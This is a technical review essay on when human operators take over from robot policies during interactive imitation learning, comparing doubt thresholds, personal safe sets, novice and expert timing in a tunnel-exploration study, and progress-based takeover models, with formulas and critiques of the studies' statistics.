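The threshold should also depend on the driver's tolerance for risk, because a driver who waits longer to take over lets the policy drift further from familiar states. The logged doubts should then be higher and the estimated permitted set larger. This is an inference from how doubt behaves, as Kelly and colleagues did not vary the driver's caution. In a footnote, they rule out real-world uses where the expert can't quickly recognize an unsafe situation and react to it. That excludes any setting where takeovers are a poor record of danger, but a developer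 would have to know this about the setting beforehand, because the threshold wouldn't reveal it.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Doubt measures how unfamiliar a state is, and it can stand in for danger because experts tend to keep some distance from failure. Menda and colleagues assume this tendency, which makes states unlike the expert's more likely to be close to failure. Kelly and colleagues rely on it too. Experts' avoidance of danger therefore leaves gaps in the data but also makes doubt a usable warning.

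On the road with parked cars, this works well, probably because almost any departure from normal driving brings the car closer to an obstacle or an edge. Other tasks routinely require the expert to go near danger. Menda and colleagues acknowledge a "conflation of safety and familiarity" in their method and give the example of bottleneck states, where the expert must pass close to an unsafe state to reach the goal. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) mentions moving a utensil close to a person's mouth. A robot that has practiced this a thousand times has low uncertainty about it, but a small error can still hurt someone. *ThriftyDAgger* therefore adds a separate estimate of how likely the policy is to fail the task.

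An expert's bad habit would have a similar effect. If a driver always passes parked cars too closely, the demonstrations are full of close passes, so the networks' predictions agree in those situations and their measured doubt is low. The driver doesn't take over during a close pass either, so the same habit causes both sources of information about risk to miss the danger.

Requesting help too often wastes time more than it compromises safety. In a driving simulation reported by *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), *ThriftyDAgger*'s automatic gate triggered requests for help almost continuously along a straight road during the first 2,000 training steps. After the same amount of training, the 2025 paper's own gate triggered them only near traffic cones and a roadblock. Disagreement between proposed actions can also be harmless. Yuan, Wu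 and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* that there are several good ways to grasp a cup, so uncertainty about the action doesn't necessarily mean that the task will fail.

It is more worrying when the networks in an ensemble agree but are wrong. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) argue in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* that using disagreement among networks to measure uncertainty can make a policy look too confident when conditions differ from those in training. In one of their tests, a person who had taught a robot arm to wipe in a straight line switched to a zigzag. The scene was still familiar, so a measure based on the old data was unlikely to rise. Their method uses the person's new actions to update its uncertainty estimate while the robot is working.

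### What became of the threshold

Kelly and colleagues used $\tau_d$ only to evaluate the finished policy. They proposed that a later system could hand control to a more conservative program on the road when doubt rose above $\tau_d$, but they did not build such a system.

Much of the later work on automatic gates sets the limit without using data from human takeovers. Hoque and colleagues base it on how often the operator can help. If the operator can accept requests in 1% of time steps, they set the limit at the 99th percentile of the doubt values from states the policy has visited. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) calibrates a fixed limit on states that the initial policy visits, with no expert labels. These methods avoid depending on one driver's sense of danger, but their limits reflect how much help is available or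 how unusual a state is, rather than any human judgment of danger.

Sirius-Fleet, a system for supervising many robots, stays closer to the original idea. In *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train its failure detector to recognize the moments before takeovers. They retrain it after each round on the newest takeovers, so it tracks the current "human perceived risk". A second detector, for unfamiliar scenes, adjusts its limit according to the share of time humans were in control. Both adjustments allow for changes in the operator's threshold.

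Zhu and colleagues asked operators to rate how dangerous the situation was when they stepped in, on a four-point scale. A 1 meant that the operator stepped in after a minor mistake, a 2 that a crash was likely within ten steps, a 3 that only an immediate takeover could prevent one, and a 4 that it was already too late. They also gave operators a target level, which rose as the policy improved, to imitate growing trust. In a simulated highway task, a policy trained with the operator's own ratings crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 58% when the target levels were used instead. The levels at which operators stepped in evidently differed enough from the targets to affect the policy's performance.

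Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, replaced doubt with a learned score $Q(s,a)$ for how bad an action is in a given state. Training pushes the score below a fixed limit $B$ where the expert let the robot continue, and above it for the last steps before a takeover:

$$Q(s,a)\le B \;\text{ if good enough},\qquad Q(s,a)>B \;\text{ if bad}$$

The score can therefore be high in a familiar state if people take over there. The score also uses the uncorrected driving that HG-DAgger discards. On a one-tenth-scale car learning a right turn, HG-DAgger stopped colliding after 223 samples of human control, compared with 311 for the new method, but its final policy weaved. Its steering was 61% jerkier than the new method's. Spencer and colleagues attribute this jerkiness to a dataset of mostly abrupt recoveries.

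Spencer and colleagues also varied the expert's threshold in simulation, where they could set it exactly. A moderate threshold worked best after 200 time steps. A very strict expert kept the car out of varied states it could have learned from, and a very tolerant one gave it too few corrections. In another simulation, the expert scored similar-looking states very differently, which limited how well the policy could do with either method of learning from the takeovers. For the real car, they had told their human expert to step in as consistently as possible. They left differences between experts to future work.

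## Where different people draw the line between safe and unsafe

People who watch the same robot head for the same obstacle take over at different points. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) uses those points to estimate each person's boundary between safe and unsafe. This boundary is a curve around the obstacle, unlike the HG-DAgger threshold, which is a level of doubt. Researchers can therefore compare it with the point where a crash becomes unavoidable.

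### Safe sets

A robot can be certain to crash well before it touches anything, because it may already be too close to turn away. Reachability analysis is a way of finding all such states. It starts from the states in which the robot touches an obstacle and works backward to every state from which the robot can't avoid them. For each state $x$, a computer can calculate a value $V(x)$, the smallest clearance the robot would have from then on if it steered as well as possible. The safe set is then

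$$\Omega=\{x\mid V(x)\ge 0\}$$

The robots in the study were simulated cars with a constant speed of 3 and a top turning rate of 1, so their tightest turning circle had a radius of 3. Suppose a car heads straight for the center of a round obstacle of radius $r$. If the car's tightest circle has radius $R$ and the obstacle's center is a distance $D$ away, then

$$V=\sqrt{D^2+R^2}-R-r$$

For an obstacle of radius 1, $V$ reaches zero when the car is 1.65 from the obstacle's edge. After that, no steering can prevent the crash.

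### The operator's version

McPherson and colleagues assume that operators predict a robot's path by running a rough simulation in their heads. The simulation may be wrong about how the robot moves, so each operator has a value function of their own, $V_S$. Operators may also want some room to spare, which is the margin $\mu$. They don't step in at exactly the same value every time, because they misjudge what they see or vary in how fast they react, so the model adds a random error $w$. The operator takes over when

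$$V_S(x)\le\mu+w,\qquad w\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

To fit this model, the researchers computed value functions $V_i$ for a range of turning rates between 0 and 3. For each rate, they looked up the values at a person's takeover points $x_1,\dots,x_p$. The average of those values estimates the margin, and their variance estimates the noise:

$$\hat\mu_i=\frac1p\sum_{j=1}^{p}V_i(x_j),\qquad \hat\sigma_i^2=\frac1p\sum_{j=1}^{p}\big(V_i(x_j)-\hat\mu_i\big)^2$$

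Maximum likelihood then selects the turning rate that makes the person's takeovers most probable. With normally distributed noise, this is the rate with the smallest $\hat\sigma_i^2$, under which the takeover values vary least. If three takeovers have values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 under one turning rate and 0, 0.3 and 0.6 under another, the first rate fits better, and the estimated margin is 0.3.

This comparison is probably biased toward slow turning rates. In the head-on formula above, $V$ changes less with distance when the turning circle is large, so the same scatter in takeover distances produces a smaller variance in $V$. Some people may therefore have thought the robot could turn faster than their fitted boundary suggests.

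### Eleven boundaries

The experiment had three phases. Each person first drove a car with the keyboard for one minute to get used to it. They then watched cars drive toward an obstacle and decided where to take over to avoid a crash. McPherson (2022), in *Towards Mutual Understanding between Mortals and Machines in Motion for Safety*, compares this phase to a game of chicken, with the takeover as the moment the person flinches. The fit uses only that moment, not the steering that follows.

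In the last phase, each operator supervised teams of robots crossing a screen with ten obstacles. A robot had an 80% chance of detecting and avoiding an obstacle. The operator had to work out from the robots' motion which ones had failed to detect an obstacle, then remove it before the crash. Removing an obstacle lost half as many points as a crash, and a new one then appeared elsewhere, so clearing the whole screen was a poor strategy.

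The researchers list 12 participants, aged 18 to 29, and analyze 11. The second phase produced 440 takeover points, which would be 40 per person. Of these, 397 lay in states that were safe under the car's true dynamics. Those takeovers may still have been needed, because a person can steer a car away from an obstacle only if they take over while the state is still safe. The other 43 came too late for any steering to prevent a crash.

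Three people's boundaries resembled the standard one, which the researchers computed from the true dynamics. Three others were close to a conservative boundary, which treats every obstacle as twice its real size. The remaining five differed in shape from both, with gradual arcs that began early. Each person's boundary comes from a single session after a minute of practice, so some of the variation might disappear with repeated measurement. Experience may matter too, since novices and experts in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) used different cues.

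### A wrong model or a wide margin

An operator may step in early because they think the robot turns poorly or because they want more room. These two causes can produce identical takeovers in one situation and different ones in another. The table applies the formula above to three invented operators. One believes the car's top turning rate is 0.75, the value fitted to one real participant. Distances are measured from the obstacle's edge in a head-on approach.

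| Operator | Takeover distance, obstacle radius 1 | Takeover distance, obstacle radius 4 | Car driving straight past with a clearance of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, no margin | 1.65 | 2.32 | No takeover |
| Believes the turning rate is 0.75, no margin | 2.00 | 2.93 | No takeover |
| Accurate model, margin of 0.24 | 2.00 | 2.59 | Takeover |

McPherson and colleagues used their data to shape a controller, not to train an imitation policy, so the effects on a training set are inferences. An operator who underestimates the robot's agility would leave out the states just before the last possible turn. The gap would be widest for obstacles that take a long turn to avoid, such as the large one above. The data would still include close passes, because this operator would allow them.

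A wide margin would remove a band of states around every obstacle, including states where the robot was in no danger. The corrections would teach the policy to avoid harmless close passes, which could be a problem if the robot later had to fit through a narrow doorway. A very small margin would leave many uncorrected close passes in the data.

The distinction also affects what a developer should do about the gap. More practice with the robot may correct an operator's mistaken idea of what it can do, but it won't necessarily change the operator's safety margin, because someone who knows exactly what the robot can do may still want more room. In that case, the developer would have to ask operators to take over later or start the robot closer to the obstacle.

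The fitted turning rate does not reliably show whether a person's takeovers come from a belief about the car or from a preference. In the model, early and gradual arcs suggest a belief that the car turns slowly, but McPherson and colleagues describe them as a preference. Someone who knows the car can swerve sharply but dislikes it when it does could produce the same takeovers.

### Unneeded takeovers

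In the last phase, the robots steered away from detected obstacles when they reached one of three boundaries: the standard one, the conservative one or the one learned from the person supervising them. The researchers counted a takeover as unneeded if all the robots near the removed obstacle had detected it and would have avoided it. They also used the 440 earlier takeover points to predict the counts.

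| Boundary used by the robots | Unneeded takeovers per trial | Relative to standard | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned from the operator | 7.31 | 58.3% | 55.4% |
| Conservative | 4.68 | 37.3% | 29% |

The learned boundary significantly reduced unneeded takeovers compared with the standard one ($p=0.0328$). The conservative boundary did too, and the two did not differ significantly from each other. The experiment therefore supports the idea that robots alarm people less when they turn earlier, but it does not show that a personal boundary works better than staying far from every obstacle.

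Part of the reason is that the researchers set the learned boundary, where the robots turned, at the operator's average takeover value. Under the model, the operator would step in before that point half the time, and the prediction for the learned boundary rests on this assumption. Moving the boundary out by two standard deviations would cover more than 97% of the takeovers but would make the detours longer. The learned boundary gave 9 of the 11 people shorter detours than the conservative one, but their questionnaires showed no clear preference between the two ($p=0.8$).

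In human-gated learning, unneeded takeovers would enter the log as corrections even though the robot was about to turn away by itself. Sirius would discard good robot steps as a result. RLIF would push the policy toward the operator's boundary, much as the learned controller does, but by trial and error.

Cautious takeovers are common on real roads too. *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites California's 2018 reports on self-driving cars, in which 64,363 of Uber's 70,165 manual takeovers (about 92%) were preventive and due to "excessive caution". The category does not establish what each car would have done without the driver, so we can't tell how many of these takeovers were unneeded. In Feng and colleagues' survey of 277 drivers, those who perceived more risk tended to trust automated cars less and to express a stronger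 intention to take over. The survey did not include any actual takeovers.

### The missing overconfident operators

The model of McPherson and colleagues includes a condition on the operator's boundary:

$$V(x)\le 0\;\Longrightarrow\;V_S(x)\le\mu$$

The operator must already consider unsafe any state in which a crash is truly unavoidable. The researchers describe this as assuming that operators do not overestimate the robot's agility, but the condition allows some overestimation if the margin is wide enough to make up for it. Someone who believes the turning rate is 3 instead of 1 would step in 0.73 from the edge of the small obstacle, which is far too late. With a margin of 0.83, the same person would step in at 1.65, just in time.

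The study excluded anyone whose fitted danger region did not contain the true one. The candidate turning rates went up to 3, so the fit could have identified overconfident people, but the analysis would have left them out. The results therefore can't show how common overconfidence is or how late overconfident operators take over. It is unclear from the paper whether this rule explains why 12 participants were listed but only 11 were analyzed.

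Excluding overconfident operators is sensible if the aim is to build a controller, because a robot that adopted their boundary would crash. But it also leaves out the people who might do the most harm to training data. An overconfident operator would take over from the policy too late, so the log would contain long, dangerous approaches with no takeover, followed by corrections that end in collisions.

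The 43 late takeovers also suggest that screening out overconfident operators would not be enough. These takeovers presumably came from the 11 people who passed the check, whose boundaries were correct on average. Ordinary variation in when they stepped in still made about one takeover in ten too late.

### Boundaries that move

More recent work suggests that a fixed boundary for each person is too simple. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, fitted a separate model to each of 16 people in a driving simulator. The drivers could turn the car's automation on or off as they passed through construction zones. Perceived risk $R$ changes from one second to the next according to

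$$R(k+1)=aR(k)+b\,d(k)+c$$

where $d$ is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The number $a$ determines how much of the earlier feeling carries over. If $a$ were 0.95, half of the extra perceived risk would remain about 14 seconds after the zone ended, so a driver might take over on an easy stretch of road because of what came before it.

In this model, drivers leave the automation on if their trust is above a personal threshold, their perceived risk is below another, or their mental workload is above a third. A driver with enough trust may therefore not take over even when the road looks dangerous. Most drivers' decisions depended on trust, perceived risk or both, while workload mattered for only one person. The automation never made an error, so every takeover was presumably unnecessary, but the researchers did not tell the drivers that it was error-free. The model fitted several drivers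 well, but not all.

A person's position relative to the robot can matter as well. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, had a mobile robot approach 61 people in a simulated rescue. Some were bystanders and others were casualties waiting for the robot to carry them. The researchers fitted a personal exponent $\rho$ to each person's safety ratings:

$$\text{perceived safety}=z^{\rho}$$

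Here $z$ runs from 0 at the minimum distance to 1 at a fully safe distance, after an allowance for the robot's stopping distance. At $z=0.5$, the average exponent gives a perceived safety of 0.82 for casualties and 0.51 for bystanders, and the most cautious bystander's exponent gives 0.14. The difference between the roles is hard to interpret because casualties gave lower raw ratings (3.85 out of 5, compared with 4.29 for bystanders). The wide spread among bystanders is clearer evidence that people judge the same distance differently. However, participants rated safety rather than taking over control of the robot, and an operator watching through a video link is neither a casualty nor a bystander.

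The same operator may also want different margins around different objects. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (Zhang and Tron, 2026) describes a drone controller that pushes back on the operator's hand near obstacles. In a demonstration, the operator asked for a stronger push near one obstacle, a weaker one near another and none near a third, which a single margin can't represent. In one simulated flight, giving the most relevant kinds of object their own settings helped modestly. It reduced the squared error in matching the operator's wishes by 23.1%, compared with 19.4% for one setting shared by all objects.

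People also differ in how often they respond. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares feedback that a robot requested with feedback that people volunteered. The amount of voluntary feedback varied much more (a standard deviation of 2.4, against 0.76), but it reflected how safe people felt far better than requested feedback did. If takeovers work the same way, letting operators decide when to step in gives a developer better evidence of perceived risk, but some operators will provide much more of it than others.

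## When novices and experts step in while watching the same robot

Experience may explain some of the differences between operators. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues at the Australian research agency CSIRO and Monash University tested this by showing the same recordings of a robot to 11 novices, 11 people with intermediate experience and five experts. In their study, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, they measured when each person stepped in and whether it helped.

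### Four tunnels, one takeover each

The 27 participants were staff and PhD students at the two institutions. They watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel networks, and their job was to help it cover as much ground as possible within a time limit. The screen showed the robot's camera view, its planned path and a 3D map that grew as it explored. To take over, a participant placed a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. Each person could place one waypoint per network, and the recording stopped when they placed it. The researchers later ran the simulation forward from each waypoint to see how much ground the robot would have covered.

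In ordinary training, two operators rarely face the same choice. The policy behaves differently from run to run, and each correction changes the situations the robot faces next, so an operator who seldom takes over may just have had a session that needed few corrections. When operators watch the same recording, they all see the same states in the same order until they step in, so differences in timing must come from the operators. Timing alone can't show whether they differed in attention, perceived risk or takeover threshold.

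The robot eventually got stuck in three of the tunnels: in a narrow passage in scenario 1, at a dead end in scenario 2, and near an obstacle after struggling with a slope in scenario 4. In scenario 3 it kept moving but took the wrong tunnel. The recordings also included earlier delays that the robot got through without help. The researchers compared each takeover with a reference time, the point when the robot had been stuck for ten seconds at the planned failure.

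### Novices stepped in first

Novices took over significantly earlier than the other two groups, whose takeovers came closer to the planned failures. The study gives the size of each effect as partial eta squared:

$$\eta_p^2=\frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}}+SS_{\text{residual}}}$$

Here $SS_{\text{effect}}$ is the variation in takeover times that a factor accounts for, and $SS_{\text{residual}}$ is the variation that no factor explains. The value was 0.10 for expertise and 0.31 for the scenario, so takeover times depended more on what the robot was doing than on the operator's expertise. Some of the scenario effect may be due only to the failures coming at different times in the recordings.

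Based on rough estimates from the printed sums of squares, novices stepped in about 70 seconds before everyone else on average, but takeover times within a single group and tunnel had a standard deviation of about 110 seconds. If the times were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen novice would step in before a randomly chosen non-novice only about two-thirds of the time.

Even this modest effect is less certain than the reported significance ($p=0.006$) suggests. The study describes a mixed-design analysis, which should allow for each person contributing four takeovers. But the 96 residual degrees of freedom are what remains if the 108 takeovers come from 108 different people. A proper test of expertise would have 24. If $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's takeover times in different tunnels, the test statistic falls from 5.35 to

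$$F=\frac{5.35}{1+3\rho}$$

and it has to exceed 3.40 to be significant at the 5% level. It no longer does once $\rho$ passes 0.19. Some people are generally more patient than others, so a correlation of that size is quite plausible.

Jiang and colleagues also report that novices' timing varied less than that of the other groups, but their check before the analysis found no significant difference in spread. The groups are also rough, because the researchers formed them after the experiment from participants' own accounts of their experience. The experts ranged from monthly to daily users of the simulator, and there were only five of them, so one unusual person could skew the group's results.

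### Why the experts waited

After each tunnel, participants explained why they had stepped in. Novices mostly mentioned obvious signs, such as the robot stopping, getting close to a wall or returning to places it had already been. (*Q-OIL* (2026) found that stalled progress also prompts takeovers by people familiar with operating robots.) Relying on these signs probably led novices to step in first, because the signs also appeared during the earlier delays and a novice could not know that the robot would get going again.

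One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself within that time. An expert gave the robot time to explore and stepped in only because its route was inefficient. After taking over in another tunnel, the same expert admitted that the robot would probably have corrected itself if they had been more patient.

The rules of the experiment could explain some of this patience. Operators could take over only once per tunnel, so it made sense to save the takeover for a failure the robot couldn't escape, and someone who knows the robot well is more likely to expect worse trouble later. In a normal training session, an operator can step in again.

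Still, experts who work with real robots describe learning to wait. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, interviewed two operators who had each taken part in about 100 runs with CSIRO's robot teams. In the experiment, the operators alternated between supervising a team and watching it explore without being allowed to guide it. After watching, one concluded that operators should "just leave them be" unless there is a clear reason to step in. An operator also recalled a cave run in which the human team took over because they didn't trust the robots, and made the robots roll over and damage their hardware. But experts' thresholds can shift, and one operator felt more inclined to intervene on a day when robot trouble had put them in a bad mood.

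In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that people corrected a more competent robot about a second earlier than a less competent one, as long as its movements didn't disguise where it was heading. Sixty people supervised a robot arm that put colored shapes into matching holes. The arm was set to succeed without help in 75% of trials for half of them and in 25% for the other half. The result is the opposite of what we would expect if people waited longer when they trusted the robot more.

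| Robot's success rate without help | Failures that people did not correct | Successes that people corrected anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.8% | 9.8% |
| 25% | 11.3% | 2.0% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and react to any sign that it may fall short, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Their timing analysis treats repeated trials as independent, which they acknowledge may overstate its certainty, but the error rates in the table come from an analysis that uses one value per person. Perhaps seeing a robot recover from trouble affects operators more than seeing it succeed. CSIRO's experts had often seen robots recover, whereas the robot arm did not recover from its planned failures unless someone stepped in.

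### Whether the takeovers helped

Takeovers generally increased the area explored in scenarios 1, 2 and 4, and experts' takeovers increased it most. In the study, robots helped by experts or intermediates explored a significantly larger area than robots helped by novices or left alone. Novices' takeovers were not significantly better than no takeover ($p=0.13$), and some reduced the area explored.

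The comparison between novices and no takeover is weak evidence that novices were no help. The degrees of freedom imply that the robot had only one unassisted run per tunnel, so the test compares 44 novice takeovers with four runs and could easily miss a moderate benefit. The evidence for the experts and intermediates is also weaker than it looks. The study reports $p<0.001$ for their advantage, but given the overall difference between groups ($F=2.97$, $p=0.036$), the test used could not produce a value below about 0.02 for any pair.

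Novices also placed waypoints less well. Most people put the waypoint near the robot, but experts consistently pointed the robot away from the trouble. Novices and intermediates often pointed it the wrong way, and in scenario 1 they sent it into the narrow tunnel. Although intermediates made some of the same placement mistakes as novices, they timed their takeovers like experts, and the area they covered was closer to the experts'. This suggests that timing mattered more than placement, perhaps because an early takeover used up the only help the robot would get.

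The novices' results did not match their confidence. On a scale from 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence in their takeovers at 7.0 on average, experts at 6.8 and intermediates at 4.2. Only 19 people gave ratings, including all five experts. The reported test statistic is 23.29, but the printed means and standard deviations give about 9. The difference between the groups would be significant either way.

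The novices had little chance to find out that they were overconfident, because the recording stopped as soon as they placed a waypoint, so they never saw what the robot did next. A developer who favored corrections from confident operators would trust these novices as much as the experts and give less weight to the intermediates, whose takeovers worked better than the novices'.

### A wrong turn that looked like progress

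In scenario 3, the robot made a U-turn and passed through an intersection. Near the end of the run, it set off down a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter one it hadn't. It was still driving normally, so the camera view probably looked fine. Only a few participants spotted the mistake, which required comparing the robot's path with the map and noticing that part of the network was missing.

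This was also the tunnel where the robot covered more ground alone than with human help. Jiang and colleagues conclude that autonomy can work better than intervention when the task suits the robot's programming. The robot may also have done better alone partly because most people stepped in for the wrong reason. The analysis seems to include a takeover time for every person in every tunnel, so people who missed the wrong turn apparently took over for another reason. The intermediate participant with the 10-to-20-second rule was describing taking over in scenario 3 because the robot was against a wall.

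Participants who stepped in before the wrong turn never saw it, because their recording had already stopped. Suppose that 20 of the 27 participants took over early and that three of the others corrected the wrong turn. The success rate among those who could have noticed it would then be three in seven, rather than three in 27. The study doesn't give these counts, so we can't tell from it how hard the mistake was to recognize. Most participants may have left the wrong turn uncorrected because they never saw it.

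In the field missions of Robinson and colleagues, an expert who was in control throughout made a similar oversight. Toward the end of a 30-minute run, the operator realized that the robots had missed an entire third branch of the course. The operator tried to drive a robot through it by hand but ran out of time. The team found 14 of the 16 hidden objects, and the operator thought the other two were probably in the unfinished section. Even an expert can evidently overlook a gap in a map while watching three robots.

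Having the robot ask for help might not solve this problem. After the tunnel experiment, most participants said they would prefer that to deciding for themselves when to step in. But a robot that asked only when it was stuck would not have asked about the wrong turn.

### What each group's corrections would teach

Jiang and colleagues did not train a policy on the takeovers, so any effects on a policy are inferences. If a robot learned from these takeovers, novices and experts would probably produce different datasets.

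| Group | Where most corrections would begin | What the corrections would show | What the data would lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Before the planned failures, often at earlier delays | Quick redirections, some toward bad destinations | Escapes from the later failures |
| Intermediates | Near the planned failures | Escapes, some in the wrong direction | Help with the earlier delays |
| Experts | Near the planned failures | Consistent escapes | Help with the earlier delays |

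None of the groups would provide many corrections for the wrong turn in scenario 3, so pooling their data would leave the blind spot almost unchanged.

A policy that imitated the novices would learn to change course at the first sign of difficulty. RLIF, which penalizes the step before each takeover, would discourage hesitation, even where a short pause lets the robot recover. If novices could step in more than once, they would probably correct the later failures too. Their data might then cover more kinds of trouble than the experts', but with many unneeded takeovers.

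Because the experts are patient, the log would contain long stretches in which the robot struggles and no one takes over. Sirius discards only the last two seconds before a takeover, so if an operator waits 20 seconds, the first 18 stay in the training data. Some of that data is useful because it shows how the robot frees itself. When the robot fails to free itself, the policy learns to keep pushing against a wall.

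Waiting also did little harm in the tunnels, where a late takeover only wasted time. In the driving simulations of Zhu and colleagues, some experts took control too late to prevent a crash.

### Experienced drivers react sooner

Some earlier work with robots agrees with the tunnel study. Jiang and colleagues cite *An Adjustable Autonomy Paradigm For Adapting To Expert-Novice Differences* (Lewis, Tastan and Sukthankar, 2013) as finding that novices told robots to stop more often than experts did. Among drivers, however, novices are usually the ones who respond late.

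Gharib, Zare-Sadeghi and colleagues showed the same 35 traffic clips to 15 new drivers and 16 with more than ten years' experience (*The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers*, 2020). Participants pressed a button when they saw an approaching hazard that required a response. Experienced drivers took 1.32 seconds on average to respond and missed 11.4% of the hazards, while novices took 3.58 seconds and missed 39.7%. The experienced group was also about 19 years older, so age or maturity could explain part of the difference. *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers* (2021) cites many studies in which young novices responded more slowly, along with a few exceptions.

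Novices may respond later even when they see the hazard as early as experts do. *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response* (2019) cites studies in which new drivers looked at the hazard about as soon as experienced drivers but took longer to respond afterwards. People responded faster to hazards they rated as riskier. In those studies, then, experience seems to change perceived risk more than attention.

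Experience with automation may help too. In *Learning from experience*, Larsson, Kircher and Andersson Hultgren had 31 drivers in a simulator respond to a car cutting in front of them. Adaptive cruise control slowed everyone's response, but less so for those who had used such a system before.

These results are compatible with experts waiting longer in the tunnels. Every clip in the driving test of Gharib and colleagues contained a hazard, so the test rewarded quick responses and hardly measured false alarms. Several delays in the tunnel recordings resolved without help, so stepping in quickly could easily be a mistake. An experienced operator who judges risk more accurately would respond sooner to a pedestrian stepping into the road and later to a robot pausing at an intersection. This is a guess, because no study here tested the same people in both kinds of situation. If it is right, experts'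 data would contain earlier corrections for the hazards they recognize and fewer corrections for harmless delays, but a wrong turn they didn't notice would still go uncorrected.

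## What prompts people to take over a robot arm

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* reports that novices in the tunnel experiment said they reacted to clear signs, such as the robot stopping. *Q-OIL*, by researchers at the University of Washington and the Toyota Research Institute, looks for a similar cue in training logs rather than in people's explanations. It examines whether a takeover tends to follow a bad action or a stretch without progress.

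Eight people who already knew how to operate robots remotely supervised a simulated arm on three pick-and-place and assembly tasks. They completed 24 training runs totaling about 200,000 steps, and a person controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those steps. The participants watched one camera view of the whole workspace and one of the gripper, and took over by moving a 3D mouse. Reinforcement learning updated the arm's policy throughout, so each person saw both clumsy early versions and better later ones.

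### Measuring progress

To judge the robot's behavior, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task, along with a value function $V^*$. The only reward was for completing the task, and each step of delay shrank it by a factor $\gamma$, which the printed settings put at 0.99. If the reference policy needs $d(s)$ steps to finish from state $s$, then

$$V^*(s)\approx\gamma^{d(s)}$$

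A state 50 steps from success has a value of about 0.61, and a state 100 steps away has a value of about 0.37. The function $Q^*(s,a)$ gives the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the reference policy.

The researchers used these two functions to compare the robot's latest action with the reference policy's action in the same state, and to measure recent progress as the change in value over the last $k$ steps, $V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})$. The quality of the latest action was nearly the same whether or not a person took over. Recent progress differed much more, and for all eight participants it was lower before takeovers than at other times.

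The researchers conclude that people respond to the recent past and not just to the current state. This seems right, but it doesn't mean that people ignore bad actions. Let $e_j$ be the number of extra steps that action $j$ costs. If the robot's actions have predictable effects, then

$$d(s_t)=d(s_{t-k})-k+\sum_{j=t-k}^{t-1}e_j$$

An arm that is no closer to its goal after nine steps has lost nine steps to errors. A single action that adds two steps lowers the value by only 2%, which a person watching a screen would hardly notice. So the result may show mainly that people add up small errors before they take over, as the operators in Zhu and colleagues' model do. A person who noticed a bad action but took a moment to react would produce a similar pattern.

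### The progress-based model

The researchers turned this finding into a model of when people take over. If $\Delta$ is the change in value over the last $k$ steps, the chance of a takeover has one fixed value, $\alpha$, when $\Delta$ is below a threshold $\delta$, and another, $\beta$, when it is not:

$$\Pr(\text{takeover})=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if }\Delta<\delta\\ \beta & \text{if }\Delta\ge\delta\end{cases}$$

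They searched for the window $k$ and threshold $\delta$ that best predicted the human takeovers and settled on 9 steps and −0.158. They then compared the model with one based on the latest action, like the simulated operator in RLIF, and one that takes over at random as often as people did. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the model predicted. The last two columns follow from the first two if people took over at 8.4% of the steps tested, the rate implied by the random model's results.

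| Model | Precision | Recall | Steps flagged | Takeover rate at unflagged steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress-based | 0.175 | 0.606 | 29% | 4.6% |
| Action-based | 0.114 | 0.449 | 33% | 6.9% |
| Random | 0.084 | 0.084 | 8% | 8.4% |

People were nearly four times as likely to take over at a step that the progress model flagged as at one it didn't. For the action-based model, the ratio was about 1.6. Progress is clearly the better cue, but more than four in five of the steps the progress model flagged had no takeover, and 39% of takeovers came at steps it hadn't flagged.

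The comparison may also slightly favor the progress model. The researchers say they used held-out data both to choose the model's settings and to test it, but they don't say whether the two sets were separate. For the action-based model, they don't describe tuning its settings in a similar way. The test's definition of a takeover is also unclear, since people controlled about a fifth of all steps but the random model's rate is only 8.4%.

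The model flags a step only if the robot has lost a lot of ground, although the researchers describe the cue as stalled progress. If the arm freezes, its value stays the same, and a change of 0 is well above the fitted threshold of −0.158. To be flagged, an arm that was 20 steps from success would have to be more than 41 steps away nine steps later, perhaps because it had dropped the object. Under the formula for $V^*$, an arm more than about 184 steps from success could never trigger the model, because its value is already below 0.158. The study's example runs do show takeovers after plateaus, so people probably react to stalls too, but the best single threshold doesn't capture this.

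### Corrections that lose ground

The same value function can grade what people did once they were in control. The researchers divided the time to success after a person's action by the time to success after the best action:

$$\text{relative time-to-goal}=\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}$$

The ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for demonstrations. If the best action would lead to success in 20 steps, these ratios correspond to 63 and 38 steps.

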